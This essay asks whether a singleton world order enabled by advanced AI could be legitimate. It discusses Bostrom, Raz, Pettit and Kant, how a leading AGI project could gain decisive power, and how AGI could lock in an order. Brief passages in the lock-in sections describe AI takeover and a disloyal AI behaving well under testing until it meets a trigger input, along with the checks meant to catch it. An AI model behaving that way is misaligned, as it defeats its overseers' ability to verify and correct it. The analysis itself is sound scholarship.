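# Whether a singleton world order enabled by advanced AI could be legitimate

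## What a singleton is and what it would take for one to be legitimate

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The agency could be a world government that held all the planet's weapons, a dictatorship that had conquered every other country, or an artificial intelligence that no person or state could overrule. People have proposed a single government for humankind since ancient times, and critics have replied that it would be unworkable, unnecessary or tyrannical. Advanced AI changes this dispute because a state, a company or a machine with a large enough technological lead might take control of the world without anyone having agreed to it. A singleton would be legitimate if the agency at the top had a moral right to rule. Whether it could have that right depends on what kind of agency it is and on what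 gives anybody a right to rule.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. In his definition, the top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Both powers are required, so an agency that collected taxes everywhere but might lose a war against rebellious provinces would not qualify, nor would one that could destroy every army on Earth but could not settle who owns what land.

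Whether something is a singleton also depends on who else is within its reach. Bostrom notes that several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach.

The definition doesn't specify who the agency is, how it came to power or how it treats people, so Bostrom's examples vary widely. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human or human institution across most fields) would be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A "transcending upload", Bostrom's term for a biological mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it became superintelligent, would also be one if it went on to dominate the world.

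Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler in the ordinary sense. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense, and so as a singleton. In the second, a moral code spreads that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. While only a few people follow the code, an outsider loses little by ignoring it. Once enough people have adopted it, and can detect and punish cheats reliably enough, holdouts do better by joining, and the code could become universal. If its rules were detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals, the result would be a singleton.

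World government is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all humankind united under one common political authority. A shared moral code does not meet that definition, and a machine might not either. Bostrom imagines a machine that only enforces certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and is otherwise so unobtrusive that people hardly notice it in their daily lives. Conversely, a world government too weak to stop a large province from seceding would not be a singleton. Arguments about one therefore apply only partly to the other. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would be a rigid, unimaginative bureaucracy given to expanding its own powers. Some would be, but a singleton could also contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants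 could choose its policies through elected representatives.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which parties acting separately produce an outcome they would all rather avoid. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton, a claim known as the singleton hypothesis. He also thinks singletons could turn out to be good, bad or neutral, but one that turned out well could still have had no right to rule.

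### The right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy" that are easily confused. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. People who disagree about the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are usually using the word in the normative sense.

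The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of belief in legitimacy, which he traced to three sources, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010): long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the system. Such belief makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit alone would. But people can accept a ruler as legitimate when it has no right to rule, and their acceptance is weaker evidence of that right under a singleton than in an ordinary state. Bostrom lists surveillance and mind control among the technologies that might help a singleton to form. A ruler with these technologies could produce as much acceptance as it liked, so that acceptance would not be evidence of its right to rule.

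Ruling well is also distinct from being legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane observe that one can sensibly ask whether an institution that serves one's interests is legitimate. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) draws a more general distinction between justifying the state and establishing a particular state's legitimacy. He argues that justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some achievable type of state is morally permissible and preferable to every feasible way of living without one. A successful argument of this kind shows that it is good for such states to exist, but not that any particular state has the right to rule any particular people. For Simmons, that right depends on the actual history of dealings between that state and those people.

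He illustrates the difference with the minimal state defended by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing. Suppose outsiders impose such a state on a people by force. It is the right type of state, and it does its job. But Simmons points out that, on Nozick's own principles, it has no more right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects would have. If he is right, a proof that humanity needs a singleton to survive would not show that any actual singleton was entitled to obedience. Some philosophers, including Buchanan, do not accept the distinction in this strict form. They hold that an institution is legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding power, and they treat legitimacy as a minimum standard of justice.

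Few people think that legitimacy requires full justice. The philosopher John Rawls argued that an institution can be legitimate but unjust, as when a fairly elected parliament passes an unfair tax. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for a lower standard. People disagree too much about justice to use it as a shared test, and progress towards justice needs institutions that cannot work if everybody withholds support until they are perfect. This reasoning is sensible for the institutions they had in mind, which do not try to monopolise force and need the consent of states for major actions. It is less obvious that people should be as patient with an authority that can defeat all opposition.

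Whether a singleton is legitimate matters because legitimacy affects how people should respond to its rules. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, people subject to a legitimate institution have "content-independent" reasons to follow its rules, or at least to let others follow them. For example, a club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to keep even a silly one. Philosophers dispute whether this amounts to a duty to obey, and some hold that a legitimate ruler may issue commands that its subjects have no obligation to obey. Even without a duty to obey, calling a singleton legitimate implies that people who think a directive is mistaken should normally not obstruct it.

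### Five standards

Political philosophers have offered many accounts of what could give a ruler this right, and arguments about a single world authority rely mostly on five of them.

The oldest modern theory of legitimacy is based on actual consent. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that no one can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Simmons defends a version of this today, in which power is legitimate only if its subjects have freely consented, and only while the ruler keeps to the terms. The usual objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that almost every state began in violence and almost none could meet this standard.

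Believers in democratic procedure think a government's legitimacy depends on how it makes decisions. They hold that if everyone can take part as an equal, the result binds even those who voted against it and never consented to it. Pure proceduralists think a fair process is enough, while others also require outcomes of a certain quality.

Rawls wrote that political power is legitimate only when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, could endorse. Citizens don't have to actually consent, but the reasons for the constitution must be ones that people of different religions and philosophies can share, so it can't rest on the truth of one creed.

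In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher of law Joseph Raz tries to explain how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. He sees authority as a service to the governed. A ruler has authority over people if they are likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow the ruler's directives than when they rely on their own judgement. This requires neither consent nor voting. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour does better to follow the local pilot than to trust the chart, and the pilot's instruction replaces the captain's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. Raz admits that his solution relies on very few ideas and that many readers found it implausible.

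Philip Pettit, the leading modern thinker in the republican tradition, starts from the idea of freedom as non-domination. People are unfree in this sense if anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. The standard example is the slave of a kind master, who is unfree even if the master treats him well for years. In Pettit's view, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

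The mechanisms for that kind of control are usually called accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens complains that the word has become a catch-all for good intentions, and he defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct, explaining and justifying it where necessary. Second, the forum can question the actor. Third, the forum can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a forced resignation. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but can expose a failure to a parliament that can.

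A world authority that published every decision, but that nobody could question or punish, would be transparent without being accountable. Scholars disagree over whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks it does, because without it, giving an account is merely providing information. A singleton would be hard to sanction because it could defeat every threat to its supremacy. If the singleton were a self-enforcing moral code, there would also be no official for a forum to summon.

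### Three singletons, five verdicts

The table gives first impressions of three cases. In the first, the nations of the world form a federal republic by treaty, with an elected parliament and independent courts, and hand over their armed forces to it. In the second, a single state gains a decisive lead in military technology, disarms the rest and governs them competently. In the third, a superintelligent machine that nobody voted for and nobody can switch off runs the world well, for the benefit of its inhabitants. The arguments for and against a single world order cast doubt on several of these impressions.

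| Standard | World republic | Conquering state | Benevolent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Doubtful: many individuals never agreed | No | No |
| Democratic procedure | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons all can accept (Rawls) | Yes, if its constitution secures basic rights | No | Doubtful: people may be unable to follow its reasons |
| Good service to the governed (Raz) | Depends on how well it governs | Possibly, if it governs well | Apparently yes |
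| Non-domination (Pettit) | Yes, while citizens keep control | No | No |

The republic does best, which fits a long tradition. Immanuel Kant condemned a universal monarchy because it would undermine the freedom and equality of individuals, but he still took a world republic to be the ideal end of political history. The republic's weak point is consent, because governments can sign a treaty on behalf of people who oppose it. A strict follower of Locke would say that those people have no obligations to the new order.

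The conquering state fails almost every standard of legitimacy, but it could meet Raz's. If its subjects would do better by following its directives, how it came to power does not automatically count against it. Simmons would take this as a sign that the standard leaves something out. A defender of Raz could reply that conquerors seldom govern the conquered well, which is historically true but might not hold for every conqueror.

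Standards of legitimacy give the most conflicting results when the singleton is a machine. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) examines a more modest case, a superintelligent authority with a bounded role, on six dimensions that include legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. It finds structural failures on four of them. Rost thinks better institutional design could fix two of these failures, which concern the limits on the authority's scope and its resilience under stress. The other two are that citizens could not follow the machine's reasons and that something far more capable than they are would permanently dominate them. Rost sees no way to fix these through design and calls for new political theory. A machine that governed the whole world would be unlikely to do better.

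Rost's diagnosis also casts doubt on the one point in the machine's favour. People who know nothing about piloting can still judge a pilot by whether ships reach port. They can judge a superintelligent ruler by its results only if they can assess those results without relying on its own reports. Even if they could, someone who sides with Raz and someone who sides with Pettit might agree on every fact about the machine, including its kindness and competence, and still disagree about whether it had any right to rule.

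If the world's voters installed the machine by referendum and kept a working power to dismiss it, the entries for democratic procedure and non-domination would look much better. But if the voters really could dismiss it, the electorate, not the machine, would be the agency at the highest level. The singleton would then be a world republic, with the machine as its very capable administrator.

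## How advanced AI could produce a single global decision-maker

A world republic would probably take decades of negotiation. A conquering state or a ruling machine could appear much faster if one AI developer got far enough ahead of the rest. Bostrom's arguments for the singleton hypothesis, which he proposed in 2005, cover both the slow routes and the fast one.

### Bostrom's case for the singleton hypothesis

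Some of his evidence is historical. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently added regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend towards larger units continues, it ends with a single one. This is probably his weakest evidence, because larger organisations have not always led to fewer centres of power. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up, and it cannot overrule its strongest members.

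Technology could also help a singleton to form. Bostrom mentions AI, better communications, and surveillance that includes reliable lie detection, which might let a ruler find conspirators before they acted. But as more of life and the economy moves online, cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. It would be less of an obstacle to a singleton based on shared values, because that kind would not need to read people's messages.

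Support for a singleton could also grow gradually if arms races and similar coordination problems that it could solve become more obvious. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the League of Nations and the United Nations were both created in response to world wars. Bostrom adds that the drawbacks of creating a singleton might outweigh the benefits, in which case "enlightened resistance" could make one less likely.

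The remaining route needs no popular support. A single agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). It could then use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that mattered most for its security.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The author calls the note work in progress and treats this outcome as one of several possibilities. Progress might instead hit bottlenecks while competitors catch up, an AI with its own aims might take over, or the world's governments might respond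 together.

Suppose the project's developers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims they intend. They must then choose those aims and write them into a constitution, a document that sets out how the AI should behave. Someone must also settle cases the constitution leaves unclear and approve any changes to it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, the board would then have ultimate control over the project's AGI systems and any systems they went on to build.

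The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. If the explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. Unless others intervene in time, the project then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In Forethought's admittedly speculative examples, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or sabotage all rival attempts to build superintelligence.

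At that point, the project decides what happens next in the world. It could give power back, perhaps by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. This matters for legitimacy because even a generous decision would come from people the rest of the world had not chosen and could not overrule. Pettit would presumably say that the project dominated everyone else until it gave its power away.

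The likelihood of this outcome depends on how fast AI improves during the intelligence explosion, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how concentrated the explosion is, meaning how far the project can manage without outsiders such as foreign chip suppliers. The longer the rapid progress lasts, the more capable the resulting superintelligence is. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but it claims only that nobody can yet rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

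A private company is less likely than a state to become the single global decision-maker. Its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, once it is clearly becoming too powerful. A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold components essential for making chips, unless the leading country shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A coalition of governments would be harder to resist, because it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies with a temporary mandate, partly because the others could oppose any member that turned authoritarian.

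Threats from rivals would work only if the rivals recognised a decisive lead while it was still forming and then risked a war on the basis of a forecast. Forethought also points out that the prospect of a world government makes excluded countries more likely to take drastic action, including stealing model weights, cutting corners on safety and launching military strikes. An attempt to prevent a singleton could therefore be very dangerous even if it succeeded.

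### How close anyone is to a decisive lead

No developer appears to have such a lead in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index on 17 November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Positions also change quickly. In late October, Google's best model had 50 points on the index and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points, one more than Opus.

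Who is ahead also depends on the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found a similar split between two slightly older models, with OpenAI's ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software. For an intelligence explosion, the lead that matters is in AI research itself, and overall scores may not show who has it.

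China's developers are behind, but there are many of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. Mozilla made a similar estimate for China in a report covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

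The real gap may be larger. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to rely mostly on private tests or unpublished answers, the open-weight models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12, possibly because their developers had trained them too closely to the public tests. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

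Even a three-month lead in AI could be decisive if the leader were advancing fast enough. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because the rate of growth would itself keep rising. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. This assumes that the follower stays three months behind. It might catch up by stealing or imitating the leader's work, or fall further back if the leader stopped releasing models.

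Some evidence suggests that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI also does a growing share of the work to build its successors. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

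A company that doubles its pace is still far from having an advantage over every army on Earth. Today's models also fall short of AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But the argument is about what happens after an intelligence explosion begins, so a close race beforehand doesn't refute it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

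Outsiders might not see a decisive lead forming. Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the same secrecy would make it harder for rival states to know when to intervene.

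The laboratories could also agree to slow down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on AI capability. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Such limits would make a runaway lead less likely, but a laboratory that expected to win the race would have the most to gain by breaking them.

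### How AGI could make an order last

A decisive lead would matter less if it faded, as the leads of past empires did. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years. This would be an extreme form of lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very hard or impossible to change. The argument requires only roughly human-level AI, not superintelligence.

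Governments have fallen in the past because foreigners invaded, or set an example that made people lose faith in their own system. They have also fallen because leaders grew old and died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers or citizens rebelled. A world government would have no foreign rivals. AIs don't age, and an institution run by loyal AIs would not depend on human soldiers and officials who might turn against it.

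To last, such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Under written laws, later generations have to guess what the drafters would have thought about new problems. With AGI, the founders could instead store a mind that had discussed many difficult cases with them, and their successors could consult it. Keeping several digital copies protects this information from accidental damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error in a particular binary digit, the majority value among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the information from any local disaster.

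The institution would then have to keep its AIs faithful to those goals. This is harder, because AIs that act in the world have to learn, and learning might change their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting the original AI whenever an important decision comes up. The institution could brief several copies differently and have them compare their conclusions. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned a lot, which the institution could often reset to a state it had already tested.

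Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could afford to have an AI watch every person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and the authors expected costs to fall. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

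MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use these methods to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and then make every military and police AI obey it. From time to time, it would reload the original AGI to check that its successors were still loyal. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

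Countries could also use AGI to enforce treaties, if each could verify that the others' military and police AIs would obey the agreement. If every country joined such a treaty, and it settled matters like territory and taxation and no member could defy it, the result would seem to meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, although no country would rule the others.

Such an order need not be a dictatorship. The same techniques could protect a ban on certain weapons, a particular religion or a democratic constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A durable singleton might therefore let its citizens change its laws but prevent anyone from abolishing elections.

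### Objections to permanence

No political order has lasted anywhere near a million years, which is an obvious reason to doubt that one could. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles into one slot. Death, foreign competition and new inventions have kept political orders changing, and advanced technology could weaken or remove all three. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks past upheaval guarantees future upheaval, but it doesn't show that the changes are about to stop.

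A more technical objection is that the AIs' values might drift despite every precaution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. A disloyal AI could also pass its tests by behaving well until it saw something that its testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The institution could place AIs under supervision whenever such an input appeared, or inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. As a last resort, it could ban any research that might change the AIs' values, and even halt technological progress. Because stagnation is an option, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth. But a civilisation that stagnated too early might be unable to leave the planet before it became uninhabitable.

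Moral reflection could also limit what founders can make permanent. If careful thought eventually leads very different minds to similar conclusions, an institution that kept thinking about ethics would reach them too, whatever its original values. An institution could then keep arbitrary goals only by refusing to pursue some philosophical questions.

All these schemes also assume that people can align AGI. Kaplan cites continuing uncertainty about alignment as a reason to avoid self-improvement without oversight. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could settle for human-level AI, accept AI whose values were only close to its own, and ban competing systems while it carried out slow, expensive checks. If alignment fails, they think the likely result is rule by misaligned AIs rather than a return to ordinary human politics.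 There might still be a singleton, but its founders would have lost control of it.

An attack could also end the order. The paper's main uncertainty about human opponents concerns cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised system but not in a divided world. The paper also makes an exception for alien civilisations, which might already be more powerful than the singleton when they met it. A reader of MacAskill's summary objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might go on fighting and evolving. This is a serious difficulty for predictions about a divided world, although MacAskill thinks such a world could also become stable if defence were much easier than attack. It is less of a problem for a singleton, which would have no such rivals.

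Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that, even if people could create an institution they couldn't later change, perhaps almost nobody would choose to. MacAskill is less reassured, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and would not have to make a permanent choice at the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks a government might reach it well before anyone had the technology to make its rule permanent.

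## Kant's argument that a world state becomes a despotism

Immanuel Kant expected any government of the whole world to turn into a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. This is probably the best-known philosophical objection to a world state, although Kant gave it only a few sentences, spread over three works of the 1790s. Scholars still disagree about what he was objecting to.

### The three passages

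The earliest passage is in Kant's 1793 essay on theory and practice, *On the Common Saying*, which Fang (2024) quotes at length in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*. Kant argues that constant war should drive states to accept a common constitution, just as violence among individuals eventually drives them to accept common laws and form a state. But he adds that a universal peace of this kind might be even more dangerous to freedom than war, by leading to "the most fearful despotism". In that case, states should form a federation under rules they have agreed on, with no single head. His evidence for the danger is that despotism had already developed more than once in states that grew too large.

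Kant put the point more firmly two years later in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He concedes that independent states are in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but he prefers even this to one power outgrowing the rest and becoming a "universal monarchy". Laws lose their force as a government's borders expand, he writes, and a "soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good before it declines into anarchy. He thinks that every state wants to secure peace by ruling the world, but that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart. These differences cause hatred and war at first, but as cultures develop, the same differences can lead to a peace that rests on lively competition. A despotism keeps the peace by sapping everyone's energies.

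The remark on size comes from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in the part translated as *The Science of Right*. Kant says that states have a duty to leave their lawless condition, and that only a universal union could bring real peace. But a union covering too vast an area could not govern or protect its members, and a number of separate unions would bring back war. He concludes that perpetual peace is out of reach, though states can and should keep moving towards it.

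In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant remarks that whoever cannot protect each member of a population from the others has no right to command that population. This remark bears on legitimacy, though it doesn't mention despotism. By this test, a world state too large to protect people from one another would have no right to rule them.

### What Kant means by despotism

By Kant's definition, a government can be despotic without being cruel. He classifies states by who holds supreme power (one person, a few or everyone) and, separately, by how the government uses it. A government is republican if the executive is separate from the legislature, and despotic if the state carries out, on its own authority, laws it has made itself, because the ruler can then treat the public will as their own private will.

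Kant compares government to a syllogism to explain why legislative and executive power must be separate. A law is like the major premise, which states a general rule, and the executive applies the rule to a particular case. Suppose the law fines anyone who blocks a road. If the official who decides whether a farmer has blocked the road can also rewrite the law, the farmer is subject to the official's wishes rather than to the law.

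A benevolent ruler can therefore be a despot. Kant mocks the idea that the best-administered government is the best form of government. Titus and Marcus Aurelius ruled Rome admirably, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus, whom a good constitution would have kept out of power. In the 1793 essay, he calls a paternalistic government, which treats its subjects like children and decides how they should be happy, "the greatest despotism thinkable."

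Kant also says that democracy, in the proper sense of the word, is necessarily despotic. He means a system in which everyone both makes the laws and carries them out, as in the ancient republics. "All" can then decide against one person who disagrees, even though they are not really all without that person.

By 1797 Kant sounded friendlier to democracy. He described a true republic as one in which citizens act through their delegates, and he called autocracy the form most likely to lead to despotism. Fang thinks Kant's view stayed the same and that he was discussing two kinds of failure. In one, a state has no settled public laws because whoever applies them can change them at will, as when an assembly also runs the executive. In the other, the laws are public and settled but serve a private interest, such as an autocrat's, so not everyone could rationally agree to them. If this is right,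 elections alone would not keep a world government from becoming despotic. It would also need an executive that could not make its own laws, and laws that everyone could rationally agree to.

### The argument step by step

The passage of 1795 is the fullest version of the argument, which has these steps:

1. The larger a state's territory, the less force its laws have.
2. Where laws have little force, the people in power rule by their own will, which is despotism.
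3. Despotism destroys the means of improvement and eventually collapses into anarchy.
4. A world state would have the largest territory possible on Earth.
5. A world state would therefore tend to become a despotism and then collapse.

Kant's conclusion that people should prefer separate states also requires that those states can improve and that a league can reduce the risk of war in the meantime.

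Kant doesn't explain why weak laws would produce despotism. One plausible reason is that a governor a month's journey from the capital can ignore the published law, and the central government can respond only with soldiers and special orders. People in the province would then live under the will of whoever had more troops nearby. This would also explain how a despotism could be both harsh and weak.

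Kant based his claim that laws lose force as a state grows on the large states he knew of, and critics such as Jürgen Habermas and Thomas Pogge have said that his historical experience was too limited to support it. Canada is the second-largest country by area, and its laws seem to keep their force even in Yukon. Kant may have noticed an effect of slow communication rather than of size.

Kant's contrast between lively competition and exhausted energies suggests why a despotism would collapse into anarchy. A despotism that discourages enterprise and independent thought has fewer and fewer resources to draw on, and once people no longer respect its laws, only force holds it together. When it can no longer sustain that force, there is no other source of order. This is a reasonable account of how some empires fell, but it doesn't establish how long the fall should take.

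### What was Kant objecting to?

Pauline Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant was objecting to creating a world state by force. In the 1780s, Kant had thought that states could compel one another to join a federation, just as individuals in a lawless condition may compel one another to form a state. He later decided that the analogy failed, because individuals without law gain something even from a bad state. States already have laws, and a union that the strongest of them imposed could destroy good laws.

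Kleingeld doesn't think the risk of bad results was Kant's main reason. If it had been, he should have allowed a just republic to force despotic states into a federation, since their people would probably have gained freedom. He didn't allow this because a people has a right to make its own laws. A despot's subjects may want to be rid of him without wanting to join a particular federation on someone else's terms.

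Kleingeld concludes that Kant's passage on soulless despotism is an argument against a global empire and leaves open a federation that states join willingly. There is good evidence for this reading. The passage is about one power that absorbs the others. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant also says that states have outgrown being coerced by others into a wider constitution. He calls a world republic correct in theory, but recommends a voluntary league because states don't want the republic. Kant also mentions the United States, a permanent union of states, without criticising it.

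Kleingeld has more difficulty explaining the 1793 essay. There, the misery of war rather than a conqueror brings states under a common constitution, yet Kant still fears despotism and blames it on size. Fang adds that Kant thought civil society usually began with violence but didn't regard every state as despotic for that reason. In Fang's view, whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. Kleingeld seems right about why states may not force others to join, but that doesn't explain why Kant expected laws to weaken afterwards. In *The Science of Right*, Kant also applies the problem of size to a union of states, which suggests that it wasn't limited to empires.

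Arthur Ripstein offers a third reading, which according to Fang takes the remark about soulless despotism to express Kant's opposition to colonialism. Kant did oppose colonialism. *Toward Perpetual Peace* condemns Europeans for treating America and the Spice Islands as if nobody lived there, and for bringing troops into India on the pretext of setting up trading posts. But these complaints appear in his discussion of how visitors and hosts should treat each other, while the remark about despotism comes under the law between states and concerns neighbouring states that might merge. A colonial empire is a good example of rule at a distance by people who don't answer to the governed, so Ripstein's reading may describe one case that Kant had in mind, but it is too narrow to be the whole argument.

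Fang holds that any world state would be in constant danger of despotism, even one that states had joined voluntarily and organised as a republic. Kant thought everyone who holds power is tempted to abuse it. He denied that subjects had a right to rebel, so he relied on public debate to restrain rulers. If people can speak freely, they gradually learn to judge laws for themselves, and a ruler who expects general opposition has a reason to reform. But people join these debates partly from a love of honour and partly because they see their interests are at stake. In a world state, the decisions would be so abstract, and the people making them so distant, that most of the public would lose interest. Only a few intellectuals might be left to object, and a ruler could safely ignore them.

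The other part of Fang's explanation is that a world state has no rivals. Kant wrote in 1786 that only the danger of war still moderated despotism. A state needs wealth to be strong, and to have wealth it must leave its people some freedom to trade and produce. That freedom then helps them become politically educated. A ruler without rivals doesn't have this reason to leave subjects free.

This reading explains several things that the others don't. It applies to the union in the 1793 essay, which states form under the pressure of war, without a conqueror. It interprets the "seeds of good" that despotism destroys as people's capacity to educate themselves politically, and it accounts for Kant's praise of competition. But Fang has to assemble the explanation from works that are mostly about other subjects. Kant's stated reason in 1795 is that laws lose their force, and Fang largely sets this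 aside as a problem that better technology could solve. The modern evidence is also weak. Fang cites a 2020 review by Joshua McDonnell, which found less political participation in larger municipalities, but the difference between a town and a city may be a poor guide to a world of eight billion people.

Fang rejects another explanation based on size, Ingeborg Maus's view that Kant wanted states to be small enough for democracy. Fang replies that the limits of democracy can't explain Kant's fear of despotism, because Kant thought a democracy could itself be despotic.

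Fang's reading seems the best account of why Kant feared a world state, and Kleingeld's the best account of why he refused to let anyone impose one. The two objections are compatible but apply to different cases. A state that conquered the world would wrong the peoples it absorbed, however well it governed them afterward. A world republic created by treaty would avoid that wrong, but if Fang is right, its citizens could still lose control of it through indifference.

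### Rawls's use of the argument

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls follows Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples fought for their autonomy. His ideal is a confederation of independent peoples. Some of them might form federations, but there would be no authority over them all. He thinks they could manage without one because peoples of the right kind would have no reason to go to war with each other.

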